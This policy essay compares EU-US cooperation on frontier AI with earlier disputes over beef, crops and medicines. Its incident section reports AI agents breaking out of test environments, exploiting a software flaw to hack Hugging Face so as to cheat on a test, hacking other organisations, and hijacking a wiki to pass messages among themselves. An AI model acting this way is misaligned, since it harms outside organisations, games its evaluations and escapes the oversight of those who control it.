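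The EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact after the November elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, because it expects a weaker president and angry voters to make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Von der Leyen called work with Congress an opportunity but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argues that incidents cross borders, and cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-September, von der Leyen had already called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), so the elections changed the EU's expectations more than its policy.

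Those expectations may be too high. Congress cannot negotiate with the EU, and Trump will conduct American foreign policy until January 2029. He can also veto bills, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats, but voters who oppose a nearby data centre do not necessarily want an international safety institution.

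Congress could still help by giving an American agency legal duties and powers over frontier models, and by letting CAISI share trade secrets with foreign authorities. The AI Office would then have a counterpart able to carry out an agreement. Republicans were already leading the Senate's talks on such a bill before the elections, so the change of control may matter less than Brussels expects.

### What happens when governments change

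Since 2009, transatlantic arrangements have fared quite differently when the presidency changed hands:

| Arrangement | New president | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic Economic Council | Obama, 2009 | It kept meeting until leaders turned to a trade treaty |
| TTIP | Trump, 2017 | The talks had already stalled |
| Medicines inspections | Trump, 2017 and 2025 | Recognition began in 2017 and the FDA finished its veterinary assessments in 2026 |
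| Trade and Technology Council | Trump, 2025 | It never met again |
| AI Office and the American AI institute | Trump, 2025 | No joint test followed |
| International network of AI institutes | Trump, 2025 | The United States stayed and pressed its own aims |

Only the Trade and Technology Council clearly fits the prediction that dialogues without legal authority collapse. It was unusually fragile because it depended on a handful of senior politicians, most of whom had left office by the end of January 2025. The Transatlantic Economic Council had no more legal authority but survived a change of party in the White House, and the Financial Stability Board has survived several. Legal force has not given much protection either, as the failed annexes of the 1998 recognition treaty and the annulled data agreements showed.

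Medicines regulation is the best evidence that contacts between agencies survive disputes between governments. During the pandemic, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency shared vaccine data and findings to an unprecedented degree while their governments were quarrelling over tariffs. Chase thinks this would have been impossible without two decades of earlier cooperation. But he also believes that trust between regulators in general fell sharply during Trump's first term, and that much of the remaining contact was at a low, technical level.

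Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026), the analyst Mark Scott argues that political distrust now blocks cooperation even where the two sides want similar things. He dates the change to the American attempt early that year to take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. One of his examples is an agreement both sides need on police access to electronic evidence held in the other's territory. Scott draws partly on workshops whose participants spoke anonymously, so others cannot easily check how widespread the distrust is. His examples also mostly involve new agreements that politicians would have to defend in public, whereas the FDA was continuing an existing one that saved its inspectors work.

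The link between the AI Office and the American AI institute was new when the US administration changed. Ministers had promised it nine months earlier, and neither office yet depended on the other. The UK AI Security Institute and the international network already work with both, so they are the more likely channels for technical contact between the EU and the United States in the near future.

Calcara and Meyers thought in April that a grand transatlantic agreement on AI was unfeasible. They suggested regular policy dialogue, formal or informal, and joint planning for AI security crises. Agencies could begin most of this without a treaty or a summit. If the agencies started early in 2027, they would have about two years to make the contacts routine before the next American president takes office. That is much less time than the FDA took to recognise all of Europe's medicine inspectors.

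## How frontier AI differs from beef and crops

The FDA could spend almost five years assessing Europe's medicine inspectors because drug factories change slowly, but frontier models change within months. AI also differs in other ways from the products in the earlier disputes. Some of the differences make a transatlantic conflict less likely than the food cases suggest, while others mean it could start somewhere else.

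### When a historical comparison is usable

An old dispute helps predict a new one only if the causes of the old outcome are also present in the new case. The hormone ban lasted because European farmers and shoppers both wanted it, the tariffs cost the EU very little, and the WTO could not strike the ban down. Anyone who expects an AI rule to last as long has to show that these causes, or equally strong ones, are present.

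Writers on AI have borrowed heavily from the history of nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are one narrow military technology, whereas AI is used across the economy, developed by private companies, and hard to detect. The analogy can mislead, as it does in the popular idea of an AI "arms race." Scholars in the review mostly reject that phrase for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a weapons system.

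Naming a proposal after an earlier programme can also obscure that programme's record. "Chips for Peace", a proposal Hatz describes, is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of today's system for containing them.

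Hatz still defends the nuclear comparison, arguing that it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Vermeer, of the think tank RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found no perfect match. The best comparison depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, nuclear-style controls might suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better guide.

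Vermeer's method is sound because it identifies the features that matter before looking for a precedent. People promoting a policy often choose the precedent first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that cars, aircraft and drugs were the best analogy for AI, and wanted AI regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA.

### Who gains and who loses

European farmers gained from the hormone ban, and shoppers lost little by it. Few European companies would gain from keeping out an American AI model, and many would lose a tool they use:

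| Group | EU ban on hormone-treated beef | EU order withdrawing an American model |
|---|---|---|
| European producers | Cattle farmers faced less competition | A few AI developers might gain customers |
| European buyers | They bought other beef | Companies and public bodies lose a tool that may have no equal |
| European exporters of other goods | Makers of a few foods faced high tariffs | Most exporters could face tariffs |
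| American producers | Ranchers lost a rich market | One developer loses its European sales |
| The American public | Some European foods cost more | People are safer if the developer fixes the fault everywhere |

This makes the Commission less likely to issue such an order. Nelson made a related point in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* (2025), that Europe's dependence on American technology complicates its ambitions as a regulator.

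Dependence also gives the United States leverage it never had in the beef dispute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. American officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic thought the problem was too narrow to justify such a broad order.

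Only days earlier, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026) and then negotiated with the White House. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June.

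This reversed the beef dispute, because the exporter's government was now stopping the sale. A dispute over access to American models is now at least as plausible as one over a European ban, and the EU would enter it with less to bargain with. French leaders responded by calling for faster support for Mistral AI. If Europe did build strong developers of its own, it would also have an industry that gains from keeping American models out, which it now lacks.

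### A few companies instead of many producers

Hundreds of thousands of American farms raise cattle, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts only about five frontier AI developers. It thinks a government could assess so few companies faster than a new industry of private assessors would.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator can deal with each one directly. Officials told Foo that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). An AI developer can also meet European rules regardless of what its rivals do, whereas one unapproved maize variety could shut every American grower out of the European market.

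Cooperation then depends on a few executives, who can decide differently. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA staff to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

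Having only a few companies also makes each decision more political. A ban on a type of beef named no firm, but an order under the AI Act will name one, probably a famous American company. President Trump's reaction to the Google fine suggests he would see such an order as an attack on the United States. Having few developers makes quiet cooperation easier but open disputes worse.

### Incidents that cross borders

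Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef protected Europeans regardless of what Americans ate, but a European ban on an AI model would not protect European computers from an agent running in an American data centre.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. According to Stan, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test they were taking. The day before, OpenAI had said it paused an unreleased model that had escaped from its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). On 30 July Anthropic reported that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests.

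Hugging Face is based in New York, but it has French founders and many European users. In Europe, the breach most clearly affected regulators. The Commission opened talks with both companies and was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that almost everything known about the breach came from the company responsible for it, although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently.

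In a second case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesman would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

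The law may not require a report on either case. Under the Code of Practice, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki posts caused no measurable harm. The AI Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased internal one. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* traces much of the uncertainty to one definition. It adds that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public library of code.

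American law has a similar gap. Fortune (2026) reported that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

Each side needs something from the other. European regulators need to know what happens inside American laboratories before release, and American companies' agents can damage systems abroad, where officials would then want answers. This mutual need is a better basis for cooperation than anything in the food disputes. But shared danger can divide governments, as mad cow disease did in the 1990s. A serious attack in Europe by an American company's agents could do the same, particularly if the company had known for weeks and told nobody. If the EU responded by extending its law to unreleased models in California, Washington would almost certainly object.

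### Thirty years and four months

Beef hardly changed during the thirty-year hormone dispute, whereas new AI models come out every four months on average, according to Goldstein's (2026) *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The gap is sometimes much shorter. In July 2026, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta all released new models within weeks of one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

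Measured in four-month cycles, the earlier procedures look like this:

| Procedure | Time taken | Model releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| First hormone case, from complaint to final ruling | 2 years | 6 |
| Crop approvals case, from the creation of the panel to its report | 3 years | 9 |
| FDA recognition of all EU medicine inspectors, from the first invitation | Almost 5 years | 14 |
| EU reform for gene-edited plants, from the court ruling to the new law | Almost 8 years | 24 |
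| Hormone dispute, from the import ban to the last settlement | 30 years | 92 |
| American restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | 18 days | None |

Disputes over individual AI models will probably be short because developers replace models so quickly, but a dispute over a rule can last as long as those over beef and crops did, because the rule will apply to each new model.

The speed of AI development also makes formal cooperation harder. If two governments spent five years learning to trust each other's tests, the tests would have changed several times by the end. The governments would do better to assess each other's testers instead, as the FDA did with European inspectorates. Amodei's proposals for slowing the most advanced work would help regulators only slightly, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with any procedure in the table except the last.

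### Security agencies

Farm, food and trade officials handled the beef dispute, and intelligence and military agencies had no reason to care about it. Those agencies do care about AI models that can find unknown flaws in software, and the June order on Anthropic's models showed how that concern can change transatlantic relations.

The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, including rules meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of the law as unprecedented because the order treated a model itself as a controlled technology and using one over the internet as an export. Companies had relied on official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access was not an export. A pending bill in Congress would grant the power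 that the department appeared to assume it already had. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Allies got no special treatment. The first exemption, on 26 June, went to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described those approved to use Mythos 5 as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

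European regulators may also ask for access to models that American agencies use in their own operations. Goldstein cites June reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking. If the AI Office demanded the source code of such a model under Article 92, it would be asking to inspect something close to an American intelligence tool, whereas veterinary inspections in the beef dispute did not risk exposing military secrets.

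Encryption is a closer precedent than beef. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for security reasons. It dropped most of the limits by 2000, after American companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers. Commercial pressure could also loosen restrictions on AI, but only if foreign customers can buy from other suppliers. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI.

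Hostile governments threaten both sides, which gives security agencies one good reason to cooperate with Europe. That should help with warnings about particular threats, but it does little for open exchange between regulators, because the agencies will want to share less about more dangerous models.

### Companies that ask for rules

The American beef industry spent years trying to get rid of a European rule, whereas several leading AI developers have asked for binding rules on themselves.

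On 28 July 2026, staff of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but it did not ask for an immediate one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the reasoning is that a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so everyone has to slow down together and be able to check that the others have done so.

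Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would stop AI systems from improving themselves without restraint.
- The government could control the pace of the most advanced work.

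Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before each new step. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement.

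Critics on the right and left see self-interest in Amodei's plan. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, and argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but small developers can't. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

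The charge is most convincing for duties that cost a company about the same whatever its size, such as an annual audit. It is less convincing for a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model to build the next one, because that would set the leading companies back most. Companies can also be sincere about a danger and still prefer the rules that suit them.

Politicians have been slow to accept the offer. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders and now saw them as a political liability.

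One cause of the beef dispute is missing here, because the US government is less likely to start a trade fight over testing and incident reporting if the companies affected say they want both. But the companies are asking for American rules, and Meta refused to sign even the EU's voluntary code. A developer could support compulsory testing by CAISI and still complain to Washington about a fine from the EU's AI Office.

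In late 1986 executives of Monsanto, later the main seller of genetically modified seed, visited Vice President George Bush to ask for federal regulation, which they hoped would reassure the public. American agencies regulated the crops, but this neither reassured Europeans nor prevented the trade dispute. An industry that accepts rules at home may wrongly expect other countries to treat those rules as sufficient.

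### No agreed measure of danger

In the hormone dispute, the United States could cite international food standards that set numerical limits, such as the maximum residue allowed per kilogram of meat. For AI, experts nominated by governments review the research in the International AI Safety Report, but the report does not set a level of risk that governments should accept.

Even basic terms are unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed American framework that would make CAISI's tests mandatory before release, and found that enforcement would depend on defining terms the framework left open. Altman and Brockman's proposed limit has the same problem, since there is no accepted scale for how far a system surpasses people.

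Without a standard to cite, Washington might be slower to bring a formal complaint about a European order. Disputes would also be harder to end, because neither side could point to a number and say the other had met it. It is easy to exaggerate how much this matters, though, since the EU kept its hormone ban even when the standards were against it.

### Do the differences defeat the comparison?

There is a strong case against using the food disputes to predict cooperation on frontier AI. European producers wanted the hormone ban, American producers opposed it, the danger could be stopped at the border, and the product stayed the same for decades. None of this holds for frontier AI. At the start of 2026, the beef dispute would have suggested that the United States would press Europe to admit American models and that American companies would oppose regulation. Instead, Washington had cut Europe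 off from two of those models by June, and American companies were asking for regulation by the autumn. Since the comparison was wrong about both the American government and American industry, there is little reason to trust its other predictions.

The food disputes are also evidence about institutions, which have changed much less than the technology. The Commission could not get national governments to lift crop bans, and it still answers to those governments on trade. USTR still works under a 1974 law. Congress took years to approve retaliation or abandon a disputed rule, and in 2026 it did not pass legislation that an industry was asking for. When Washington restricted Anthropic's models, the Commission's first public response was to complain of discrimination, the same idea that trade lawyers had used to build much of the case against the hormone ban.

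Institutions change slowly, which also explains why disputes over a new technology can resemble old ones. A trade ministry that knows how to impose tariffs will consider them for any product. When a search engine company was fined, President Trump threatened tariffs, much like earlier threats over cheese.

The reply is weaker for decisions that a president or minister can make alone. The June order used a 2018 statute in a way nobody had tried before, and it took effect the same day. The food disputes are therefore a fair guide to how long governments take to write laws, recognise each other's tests or settle a trade case. They are much less useful for predicting sudden decisions to cut off access to a model, which officials may be able to make without even consulting the trade ministry.
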